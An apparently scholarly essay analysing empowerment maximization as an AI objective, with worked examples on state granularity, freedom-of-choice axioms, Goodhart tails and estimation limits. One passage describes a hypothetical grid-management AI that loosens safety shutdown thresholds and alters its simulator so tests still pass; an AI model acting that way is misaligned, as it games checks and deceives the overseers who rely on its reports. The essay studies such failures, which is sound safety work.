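Effects can be measured at the person's senses or in the world. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that in a world made only of text, a command that echoes whatever she types would nearly maximize the effect of her actions on what she perceives. An assistant that measured effects at her senses would have little reason to give her any other command. Cannell's remedy, as for the mirror, is to measure states of the world, so that what she perceives at once is only a small part of what counts. But a screen is part of the world too, and a black-and-white one with a million pixels has more distinguishable states than almost anything else in her house.

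Designers also have to define her actions. The formula treats a person as a black box that sits outside the world and can always send any signal into it, but Cannell notes that a real agent is inside the world, where something could cut the wire that carries its signals. He wants the AI to learn a flexible concept of physical influence instead of watching one fixed output. The definition affects what the assistant will protect. If only her keystrokes counted as actions, the assistant would have no direct reason to keep her able to walk.

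An assistant that maximizes another agent's empowerment can help or obstruct that agent, depending on the horizon. Cannell describes a test by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which the agent being helped can reach a large reward at the end of a maze tunnel. The assistant gets out of the way if its horizon is long enough, but with a shorter one it blocks the tunnel, because entering would temporarily leave the other agent with fewer options. In the comments on the essay, Zhao warned that a cutoff set too far ahead would stop people from ever spending their money, and that any fixed cutoff would cause odd behavior near it.

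Someone must also decide whose empowerment counts. Cannell considers targets ranging from a few people to all of humanity, animals and even the dead. He thinks an AI that empowered a few specific people might try to end human reproduction, and that this becomes less likely as the target gets broader. The AI also has to recognize the same person over time. When a commenter feared that an empowerment maximizer might leave people mutilated and only half preserved, Cannell answered that this would be a failure to recognize a person's future self, not a failure of optimizing empowerment. His answer moves the possible mistake from the formula to another part of the system, which designers also have to get right.

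Her options also depend on other people. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of how economists compare sets of options, describes a shopper who seems free to buy anything she can afford at current prices. If there are only a few buyers, choosing differently would change the prices, and she might no longer be able to afford what she wanted. An assistant therefore has to assume something about how everyone else will respond to work out what she can get. Heitzig and Potham's assistant averages over the goals that other people might have.

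They are unusually open about their proposal's inputs. Besides models of people and the world and a set of possible goals, the proposal needs seven numbers, which set how the assistant treats delay, unreliable options, inequality between people, power that varies over time, risk, the distant future and its own optimization pressure. The axioms limit some of these numbers but don't fix them. For instance, the exponent ζ only has to exceed 1, but its exact value can change which option the assistant chooses.

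### How a finer description reverses a ranking

Deciding which differences between states count is harder than choosing a number. Suppose an assistant can give a person either a rail pass or a cinema pass. The rail pass takes her to whichever of three cities she picks. The cinema pass lets her stay at home or go to a cinema, where she can take any of 100 seats. Both passes work reliably, so her empowerment depends only on how many different outcomes she can bring about.

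| What the model records | Rail pass (bits) | Cinema pass (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Where she is | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Where she is, and her seat in the cinema | 1.58 | 6.66 |
| Where she is, and her seat in the cinema or on the train | 9.23 | 6.66 |

The assistant prefers the rail pass if the model leaves out seats. If the model divides "at the cinema" into 100 states, the assistant prefers the cinema pass, although neither the world nor what she wants has changed. If the model also includes which of 200 train seats she occupies on arrival, the assistant prefers the rail pass again. The calculation is correct in all three cases.

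The extra detail raises her score only if she controls it. If the cinema assigned seats at random, its pass would stay at 1 bit even if the model recorded every seat. Effective empowerment doesn't solve the problem, because people often vary their trivial choices. If she goes to the cinema half the time and sits wherever she feels like, her effective empowerment is about 4.3 bits, still far more than the rail pass could give her when the model leaves out train seats.

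Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same difficulty, because it depends on which goals are included in its set of possible goals. The cinema pass is worth 6.66 bits if sitting in each seat is a separate goal, but 1 bit if the only goals are being at home and being at the cinema. Their coverage axiom, which requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, allows both sets. They suggest deriving the set from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, which requires no data about a particular person. That would probably leave out most of the seats, but only by putting information about what people want into the objective.

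The opposite mistake is to merge states that differ in an important way. If a model represents a house the same way whether or not someone is reading its owner's letters, the assistant will give up her privacy for any small gain in something the model does record. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that full optimization can drive such neglected features to their minimum. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this isn't always harmful overall. In his example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. An optimizer that counts only happiness drives beauty to zero and ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if happiness and beauty both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. The harm from an omission therefore depends partly on how much of the neglected thing people started with.

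### Counting freedoms without judging them

Economists and philosophers met this problem earlier, when they tried to compare how free people are without judging what they are free to do. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one way to do it. The axioms concern menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one:

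1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Anyone who accepts all three axioms and ranks menus consistently has to rank them by the number of options. For example, a menu of tea and coffee ranks equal to a menu of juice and milk. Tea alone equals juice alone by the first axiom, so adding coffee to each makes tea and coffee equal to juice and coffee by the third. Coffee alone also equals milk alone, so adding juice to each makes juice and coffee equal to juice and milk. The same steps work for larger menus, and the second and third axioms together make a longer menu better than a shorter one.

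When actions are reliable, channel capacity ranks menus in exactly this order, since log₂ k rises with k. An empowerment maximizer in a world without noise therefore behaves as if it accepted all three axioms. Heitzig and Potham similarly base their measure on axioms of neutrality, monotonicity and independence.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakened the axioms one at a time and traced the result mainly to the first. If a second option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, the axioms allow just one other ranking, in which all menus are equally free. If we also keep only the part of the third axiom about adding options, the remaining rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings depends on what the options are.

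The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he compares being allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg with being allowed only to walk home. Sen thought it would be "absurd" to say that he had as much effective freedom when he could only hop as when he could only walk. He also denied that three options a person finds terrible give her as much freedom as three she finds excellent, but channel capacity is 1.58 bits in both cases.

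The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar objection in a 1979 essay on negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had fewer traffic lights per head. Traffic lights stop most city dwellers every day, while only a minority practice a religion in public, many of them only once a week. Someone who counted only restricted acts could conclude that Albania was the freer country. Taylor thought this was plainly wrong, because worship matters far more to people's lives than an uninterrupted drive. An assistant that maximized capacity could likewise give up religious freedom for fewer traffic stops if its model of the world recorded journeys in more detail than beliefs.

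### Freedom apart from its content

Ian Carter's 1999 book on measuring freedom is the fullest defense of the opposite view. Carter accepts that some freedoms are worth more than others, but argues that freedom also has value independent of the particular things a person is free to do. Part of his argument is that people can't foresee what they will come to want or discover, so they have reason to value having options in general, including some they can't yet name.

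Carter's argument supports giving weight to options that nobody currently wants, as empowerment does, but it doesn't support valuing only options. He treats the amount of freedom as one value among several, so he can say that Albania would be a worse place to live even if it somehow scored higher on freedom. An assistant whose only objective is empowerment has no other value to weigh against it.

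It also matters why freedom is valuable. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes freedom's intrinsic value from its instrumental value as a means to other things. According to Foster, Pattanaik and Xu were mainly concerned with intrinsic value. Cannell's argument depends on instrumental value, since he expects control to help people achieve their goals. On that view, an option that helps nobody achieve their goals shouldn't count.

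Carter also needed a way to count acts without deciding which differences are important, and he proposed measuring their physical extent in space and time. This gives every act a size, but it would also count each cinema seat. Barberà and colleagues describe a related approach that compares menus by volume when there are infinitely many options. The result can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose one instrument can play any pitch from 100 to 200 hertz and another any pitch from 1,000 to 1,200 hertz. The second has twice the range in hertz, but in octaves, which musicians use because of how people hear, the first covers a full octave and the second only about a quarter of one.

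A compromise would be to ignore only the options that no reasonable person could want. Barberà and colleagues report a short proof by Jones and Sugden that this is incompatible with treating all single options alike. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding hopping to a menu that contains only walking should then change nothing, while adding walking to a menu that contains only hopping should increase freedom. The menu with both therefore offers the same freedom as walking alone and more than hopping alone, so walking alone offers more freedom than hopping alone. This contradicts the rule that all single options count alike. Designers who tell an assistant to disregard worthless options therefore have to let it rank some situations by what people prefer.

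Counting also involves an assumption about preferences. Foster describes a method, due to Kenneth Arrow, that gives each possible preference a probability and averages the value of the best option on a menu. If every possible order of preference is equally likely, this method can give the same ranking as counting. For example, if values are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k options is worth k/(k+1) on average, whichever options they are. Someone who believed that people were as likely to prefer hopping as walking would therefore rank menus by size. The reward guarantee for effective empowerment uses the same kind of even spread, but includes it as an explicit assumption.

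### How much a safe objective has to contain

Even a goal-agnostic objective may involve assumptions about people. Marklund and colleagues give a lower bound, under certain conditions, on how much information about people's values a safe objective needs. In their model, designers choose a fixed proxy that scores outcomes and carries some information about the designers' true reward. A very capable agent that knows how its environment works then chooses the plan that scores best on the proxy.

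The model compares the agent with two baselines. The first is the best average result of a plan chosen in complete ignorance. Marklund and colleagues imagine a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. The second is the best average result of a capable agent that maximizes an uninformed objective, meaning one chosen without any information about the true reward or the environment. They expect this result to be far worse, because a superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A catastrophe is any average result below a safety threshold v, which lies between the two baselines.

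To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must satisfy:

information about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ u)

Here u is the average result of the best uninformed objective plus half its standard deviation. The number p measures attainability. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, average this over the environments it might be in, and let p be the largest such average for any outcome. The remaining factor is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are:

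D(v ‖ u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and the agent can bring about only one outcome in 1,000, which the designers can't identify in advance. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can reach, which takes about 1,000 entries on average. The top outcome will almost certainly be out of reach, so for the agent to end up somewhere safe half the time, about half of those 1,000 entries must be safe. Raising the share of safe outcomes from 1% to 50% takes D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, per entry, so the proxy needs about 2,300 bits of information.

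Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If p were one in a billion and the other values stayed the same, the minimum would be about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. For an AI that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. For D to reach that size, u would have to be extremely close to zero.

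The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The factor 1/p then depends on whether the agent can reach any member of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor could still be in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes are often all attainable or all unattainable. But if people cared about only a few broad kinds of outcome, and a capable agent could bring about any kind, the factor would fall to 1, and 2.3 bits would meet the bound in the simplified case.

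### Whether the theorem covers empowerment

The theorem seems to count against empowerment. It requires an objective to carry some information about a person's true reward, and the formula for channel capacity carries none, since it is the same whatever she wants. If empowerment counts as an uninformed objective, we don't need the theorem, because by definition empowerment can't do better on average than the best uninformed objective, which Marklund and colleagues assume does badly.

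But empowerment in its usual form, like Heitzig and Potham's measure, falls outside their conditions because it depends on how the environment works. Suppose a woman spends the afternoon in a room and never tries the door. Her afternoon goes the same way whether the door is locked or not, so a proxy that scores only what happened gives the same score in both cases. Her empowerment is higher if the door is unlocked, because it depends on what would have happened if she had tried to leave. If the description of the outcome included the lock, and the physical laws were fixed and known in advance, her empowerment would depend on the outcome alone and would count as an uninformed objective.

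The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of the set of results that the agent's plans can produce, and this condition matters more for an assistant. It fails when the environment contains a person who knows what she wants and acts on it. If the agent gives her ten labeled switches, she will probably like the future that follows, even though the agent knows nothing about her tastes. Information about her values reaches the world through her choices instead of through the proxy. Defenders of empowerment rely on this, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it works only if she can use what the assistant gives her. Scrambled switches would have the same channel capacity, so an assistant that maximized channel capacity could just as well give her those, and then her choices would carry none of that information.

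The conditions also make all uninformed objectives equally good on average. If every outcome's value comes from the same distribution and is independent of what the agent can bring about, an objective that favors living people with many options does no better on average than one that favors heaps of gravel. Defenders reject this conclusion because they think nearly everyone's goals go better if they are alive and in control. They argue that an objective could reflect this and do well without information about any particular person. Their belief is reasonable, and there is much more evidence for it than for the belief that gravel serves people's goals. But it is still a belief about human values, and designers who chose to maximize empowerment would be building it into the objective. People who want to give up an option permanently are exceptions to it.

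"Goldilocks' Law", Marklund and colleagues' positive result about limiting optimization pressure, requires the proxy to carry some information about the designers' values, however little. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a goal-agnostic assistant whose objective contains none. The two common ways they mention to limit pressure, keeping a trained system close to its starting behavior and stopping its training early, also limit how useful the system can be. They therefore suggest studying agents that keep updating their objective by watching people, asking them questions and receiving feedback, which would mean giving up goal-agnosticism.

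### Whether structure is easier to check than values

Defenders can accept that a goal-agnostic objective still has parts to specify and prefer it anyway, because those parts may be easier to get right. Heitzig and Potham limit their measure to features that they believe an AI can reliably infer from its model of the world, and call this information "rather structural than semantic". Whether a door is locked and how often a machine fails don't depend on anybody's wishes, and an assistant can test its beliefs about them. A person's current goals are harder to check, because her behavior may fit several goals equally well. Structural mistakes may also be easier to repair, because engineers who discover, for example, that an assistant is collecting mirrors can correct the formula once for everyone it serves.

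The reply is convincing for some of the choices. Designers can decide between measuring perceptions and measuring the world by looking at what each would reward, and they can check an assistant's model of a door by opening the door. Cannell's point that a capable AI must solve such problems for its own purposes is also somewhat persuasive here.

It is less convincing for the horizon, for whose power counts, and for which differences between states matter. Inspecting a cinema won't reveal whether its seats should count as different outcomes, because that depends on whether people care where they sit. If a model could record 1,000 separate details of the world, designers would have to decide whether to include each one, in addition to choosing Heitzig and Potham's seven numbers. A capable AI's own needs wouldn't settle which details to include, since it might have to track every seat to predict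 where people will go.

Designers could settle many of these questions with general knowledge about people, such as that most care more about which city they are in than which seat. Such knowledge changes more slowly than one person's plans for the afternoon and is easier to check against what many people report. An objective built this way would depend much less on guesses about individuals than ordinary goal inference does, but its judgments about what matters to people could still be wrong.

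Mistakes of this kind may be easy to fix one at a time but hard to prevent as a group. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but nobody could list all the others in advance. Similarly, designers who noticed an assistant handing out cinema passes could merge the seats into a single state. The assistant would then favor whatever other trivial detail people control and the model still records.

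## What strong optimization does to the gap between measured and real control

A flaw like the cinema seats does little damage while an assistant seldom runs into it. A stronger search runs into it more often, and what happens then depends on how large the errors in the score can get. The usual way to study this is to treat a measure as the true goal plus an error:

M = G + error

M is a person's measured control, and G is her real control. An assistant that optimizes M keeps only the options with the highest M. If G and the error in M are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any gain in M is a gain in G. This is true however strict the selection becomes, so more optimization pressure keeps making the person better off.

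### How large the rare errors are

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare. Exponentially distributed errors become rarer more slowly, and power-law errors more slowly still. With the power law used below, an error twice as large is only eight times as rare.

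The table gives the average goal of the selected options, in standard deviations above the average of all options. The error is as variable as the goal in every column. The goal is normally distributed in the first case and uniformly distributed between a minimum and a maximum in the other two.

| Share of options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
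| 1.4% | 1.80 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.04% | 2.55 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

With exponential errors, stronger selection raises the goal value of the selected options at first, then stops raising it. Once the required score exceeds the highest possible goal value, raising it further increases the error an option needs but doesn't change the distribution of goal values among the selected options. With power-law errors, an option's goal value affects its chance of selection less and less as the required score rises, so the goal values of the selected options drift back toward those of a random sample.

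Goodhart's law is called weak when extra pressure stops doing any good and strong when it does harm, but researchers draw these lines in slightly different places. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between M and G among the selected options, which slowly approaches zero even with normally distributed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case "benign" because the goal itself keeps rising, and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its lowest possible value.

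A close match between measure and goal offers only limited protection. Even if we shrink the power-law error until M and G have a correlation of 0.99, the average G of the selected options peaks when we keep about the top 4%, and stricter selection lowers it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion about training language models. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, very strong selection leaves the true value no higher than it would be without selection. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the true value without limit. They also examined two reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, and found scores mostly consistent with thin tails. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that optimizing such scores too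 hard lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors aren't independent of the true value.

### Errors that go with bad outcomes

When errors depend on the goal, even normal errors can be harmful. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be large when the goal is low. The share of a selected gain that is real is then:

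(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal and the error are equally variable, the share is one half whatever c is. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error, because a + c is then always positive. Otherwise, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −1/4, so each extra point of M lowers G by a quarter of a point. This could happen with an assistant if the changes that add most to measured control also tend to confuse people.

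Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error in the score is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only for options of middling value. Almost all options with extreme scores then come from this middling group, so their true value is at most one standard deviation above average, however high the score cutoff is.

Heavy tails make this dependence much more damaging. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the error tends to be larger when the goal value is smaller. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001, and doubling the required score cuts that average by three quarters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heaviest where the goal value is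 worst. Selecting for M then pushes the average goal value down without limit.

We can't tell from these models which kind of error empowerment has. But they show that an assistant's designers would need to know how the errors behave in extreme cases, and testing on ordinary cases reveals little about that.

### A score with a ceiling

Unlike the measures in most of these models, channel capacity can't grow forever. A person's actions can't carry more information than it takes to specify which actions she chose. If she has N possible sequences of actions within the horizon, her capacity is at most log₂ N bits. A keyboard with 64 keys, for example, allows at most 6 bits per keystroke, or 600 bits for a hundred keystrokes. An assistant can raise this limit only by giving her new actions, and designers can raise it by choosing a longer horizon.

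Kwa and colleagues note that a ceiling on the reward prevents the catastrophic case they study, because no option can score highest through an extremely large error. But they also warn that a ceiling can make the reward wrong in a new way. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward ignores profits and losses beyond some limit, the system has no reason to keep a loss from growing past that limit.

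Harm can also be unbounded when the score is bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that when a measure has no long upper tail, its largest errors are terrible outcomes that score as acceptable. Capacity fits this description. The person with ten scrambled switches gets a future worth 0.5 on average. If one of the 1,024 futures is a disaster worth −1,000, her average falls to about −0.48, and if it is worth −1,000,000, her average falls to about −976. Her capacity is 10 bits in all three cases.

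Worlds that reach the ceiling are also unusual, because every possible sequence of actions must reliably lead to a different outcome. Pressing an elevator button twice would have to do something different from pressing it once, and a misspelled word couldn't produce the same result as the correct one. Ordinary devices often respond the same way to different actions, and people rely on this because they make mistakes. An assistant that raised capacity to the ceiling would have to remove this duplication.

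Once several worlds reach the capacity ceiling, they all get the same score, including the scrambled ones. Stronger optimization then leaves the assistant indifferent among them, so its choice depends on something other than the score, such as how common each kind of world is among the plans it considers.

For example, an assistant might draw some panel designs at random and build the one with the highest capacity, breaking ties at random. Labeled panels with one to nine switches make up 98% of the possible designs, with each size equally common. The other 2% are ten-switch panels, of which half are labeled and half are scrambled.

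| Designs considered | Average capacity (bits) | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.75 |

Measured control rises to its maximum as the assistant compares more designs. Its value to her peaks when the assistant compares only four, then falls because the search finds more ten-switch designs, half of which are scrambled so that she can't read them. The final value of 0.75 is the average of the readable and scrambled ten-switch designs. If nine in ten of them were scrambled, it would be 0.55.

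Strong Goodhart occurs here without a heavy tail or an error in calculating capacity. It is less extreme than the worst cases above because she still gets something of value on average. The source of the designs affects how bad the ceiling is, since nearly all randomly wired panels would be scrambled.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power, W, has the same upper limit as capacity when each outcome is a separate goal. But a person reaches that limit only if she can, with certainty, get whichever outcome she wants. So if an assistant maximized W and was right about what she understood, it would be indifferent only among worlds she could use.

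### How long a menu should be

The gap between the two measures also appears when nothing is scrambled. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu of k options, each of which reliably leads to a different outcome. The person wants one of them but sometimes picks another by mistake. She finds the one she intended with probability:

q = e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

The intended option has a weight of e^b and every other option a weight of 1, so a higher b means a more careful person. A longer menu gives her more ways to go wrong. Her capacity is log₂ k however careful she is. Leaving out discounting, her goal-based power is:

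W = log₂ (k × q^ζ)

With b = 3 and a reliability exponent of ζ = 2, the results are:

| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Capacity (bits) | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.36 |

Capacity keeps rising, while goal-based power peaks and then falls below zero. To find the peak, we can treat k as a continuous number and ask when one more option stops raising W. Apart from a constant, W is proportional to ln k − ζ ln(e^b + k − 1). Its slope is zero when:

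1/k = ζ / (e^b + k − 1)

which gives k = (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1). For b = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.1, so the best menu has 19 options. A more careful person with b = 5 would get 147.

Effective empowerment, which counts the actions she tends to take, doesn't help here. If she is equally likely to want any of the options, she chooses each equally often, mistakes included, so her effective empowerment is also log₂ k.

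The exact peak depends on ζ, which designers choose. If ζ were 1, W would have no peak and would rise toward a limit of 4.33 bits. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. With that value, someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and someone for whom chance picks one of the k has −log₂ k bits. But here too, choosing ζ = 2 can reduce how often people get what they want. If someone is equally likely to want any of 1,000 outcomes, she gets the right one 2% of the time from the full menu but only 1% of the time from a menu of 19, which usually leaves it out.

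We can show the gap without ζ by measuring how much the outcome depends on her intention rather than her action. If every option on the menu is equally likely to be the one she wants, the mutual information between her intention and the outcome is 0.72 bits with two options. It peaks at 1.45 bits with nine and falls to 0.06 bits with 1,000. With a very long menu, her actions have large effects that are almost unrelated to her intentions.

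### What the assistant gives up to raise the score

In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, full optimization drives features omitted from the robot's score to their minimum because its time and materials are limited. If some resources were still going to an omitted feature when the process settled, the robot could move them to an included one and score higher. The argument assumes that more of any included feature always raises the score.

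Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, if each further unit of a resource adds less value than the last. Second, a feature the objective omits must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage.

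Capacity doesn't measure several parts of real control, including whether a person knows what her actions do, whether she can learn by trying things, and whether she can keep what she has chosen. Providing some of these takes effort that an assistant could otherwise spend on adding options. Suppose an assistant has 100 hours, a switch takes ten hours to build, and giving a switch a simple, labeled effect takes another two. It could make eight labeled switches, which have 8 bits of capacity and would let her get a future with an average value of 0.996. To maximize capacity, it would instead make ten scrambled switches, which have 10 bits of capacity but would give her an average value of only 0.5.

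With 120 hours, the assistant could make ten labeled switches. If her panel has room for only ten, they give the maximum capacity with or without labels, so the assistant would gain nothing by labeling them or by leaving them unlabeled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that more of an included feature always raises the score no longer holds in this case. Their result therefore applies best while the assistant is short of resources, and the indifference argument applies once it has enough.

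How far the person's welfare falls depends on what happens to her when she understands nothing. Her welfare is still 0.5 on a panel of mostly pleasant futures, but her ignorance could kill her in a world where most ways of acting are dangerous. A longer horizon would give the assistant a reason to keep her alive, but not to protect her from a future she would survive and hate.

The score also leaves out the use of power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can earn a large reward M at its final goal but then spends a long time away from that goal. A faulty proxy also gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at an intermediate goal. Collecting M once every hundred steps averages only M/100 per step, so the agent does better by this proxy if it stays at the intermediate goal and never goes on to the final one. The assistant that hovers instead of landing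 a spacecraft makes the same kind of mistake. Giving empowerment only a small weight next to ordinary rewards may not prevent this, because a small reward that the assistant can collect at every step can outweigh a large one that it collects rarely.

### Errors in estimating control

The argument so far assumes that the assistant calculates capacity correctly, but in practice it would have to estimate capacity, which adds more error. If an assistant compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the best-looking plan will seem about 3.2 bits better than it is. This error is harmless when the plans are equally good, but becomes harmful if the assistant tends to overestimate control in situations that are bad for people.

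Large amounts of information are especially hard to measure. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that look at N samples and report a minimum value for the mutual information. They require the minimum to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever process produced the samples. They prove that with 50 samples or more, such a method will almost never report more than:

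2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, an assistant can therefore guarantee at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits. To guarantee the 600 bits of the keyboard example, it would need about 10⁸⁹ samples, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The limit exists because a sample may not show how many outcomes are possible. Someone who has seen 1,000 outcomes without a repeat can't tell whether ten million outcomes are possible or ten trillion, because a repeat would be unlikely either way. Yet the outcomes could carry far more information if ten trillion are possible.

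This limit matters little for a panel of ten switches, but it matters most at the high values that a strong optimizer looks for. An assistant that trusted only guaranteed minimums from a million samples couldn't credit any plan with more than about 47 bits. It would be indifferent among all the plans that reached this figure, just as it is at the true ceiling. If it used estimates without a guarantee, it could tell such plans apart, but the estimates could be wrong by any amount.

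McAllester and Stratos still propose a way to measure it, by estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. The estimate can be too high or too low, but the method gave realistic values in their tests. An assistant can also use what it already knows. For example, if it understands how a keyboard is connected, it can calculate the capacity without trying every string of keys, though the result is only as reliable as that understanding.

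Better estimation would fix only this part of the problem, because the scrambled panel scores 10 bits even when the calculation is correct.

### What gentler optimization can and can't fix

In the panel example, an assistant that compared four designs did better for the person than one that compared 1,000. Limiting the search works there because useful panels are common and scrambled ones are rare. A limited search protects people from errors that only a thorough search would run into.

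It is hard to know when to stop optimizing. If each kind of ten-switch panel made up 0.01% of the designs instead of 1%, a search of 100 designs would give an average value of about 0.99, but a search of 10,000 would give 0.78. Nobody could find this drop by testing smaller searches. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that to predict where a measure will fail, designers would have to know how its errors behave in extreme cases, which would require an exact description of the goal they couldn't write down. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization in advance, and they consider strong Goodhart a plausible default without such a limit.

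Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is more cautious about assuming a default outcome, because optimizing a flawed measure need not make the true value rise and then fall. If a score is too high by the same amount everywhere, it still ranks every option correctly, so optimizing it harder does no harm. Whether capacity fails therefore depends on which errors it contains and whether the assistant can reach the options they affect. The scrambled panel is a ranking error, because it scores higher than a smaller panel that people can read.

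Keeping a system's behavior close to a safe default also limits optimization pressure, but a flaw may lie close to the default too. In Wahi's example, an automatic process rewrote the instructions for an AI system that looked for defects. One rewrite raised the share of the system's explanations that an AI judge approved from 23% to 80% by using words the judge preferred, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

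Kwa and colleagues prove that staying close to a default also fails when scores have heavy tails. A system could behave normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and once produce an output mistakenly scored at a million. Its average score would rise by 10, but its behavior and true value would barely change. The ceiling on capacity rules out this particular failure. If no result can exceed 10 bits, an assistant can't raise a person's average capacity from 5 bits to 7.5 with a rare extreme result. It has to change what it does much of the time, which people are more likely to notice.

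Soft maximization, which favors better-scoring actions without always taking the best, can't correct a wrong ranking. At any level of optimization pressure, it is equally likely to choose two worlds with the same score, such as one with a labeled ten-switch panel and one with a scrambled ten-switch panel. It is more likely to choose the scrambled panel than a labeled one with nine switches, though lower pressure makes the difference smaller. If gentler optimization protects people from scrambled panels, it does so because most of the alternatives are already safe.

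Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways of adding the missing information. One is to forbid the robot to change any feature that its objective leaves out. Gains in the score are then real gains, and an assistant could add switches only if the person understood her panel as well as before. They admit this is hard when nobody has a full list of the features. The other is to let the person regularly replace the objective with one that covers what matters most to her then. If the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she can intervene, each step can leave her better off. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. But someone has to know which features matter most to her, so the objective is no longer goal-agnostic. The robot must also not interfere with her ability to change the objective.

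Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use of their measure, as a limit on what an assistant may do while pursuing another objective. For example, the assistant could follow a person's instructions provided that long-term human power didn't fall. Such an assistant has no reason to search for the highest power score, although it may still look for plans that reduce people's real power without lowering the score. Heitzig and Potham warn that in some situations no available action might satisfy the rule. The assistant would also need another objective, which could be misspecified in the ordinary way.

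## What experiments show

Most of the failures described so far come from theorems and calculated examples. Researchers have also trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, usually in small simulated worlds with simulated people. These assistants often helped, but the experiments put little optimization pressure on the measure, and researchers rarely checked people's real control separately from their empowerment scores.

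### One person's control at another's expense

Space is often limited, so an assistant that gives one person more control may leave someone else with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in simulated 5-by-5 grids shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal and get a new one when they arrive. The assistant can move the boxes that stand in their way.

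The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach her current goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
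|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
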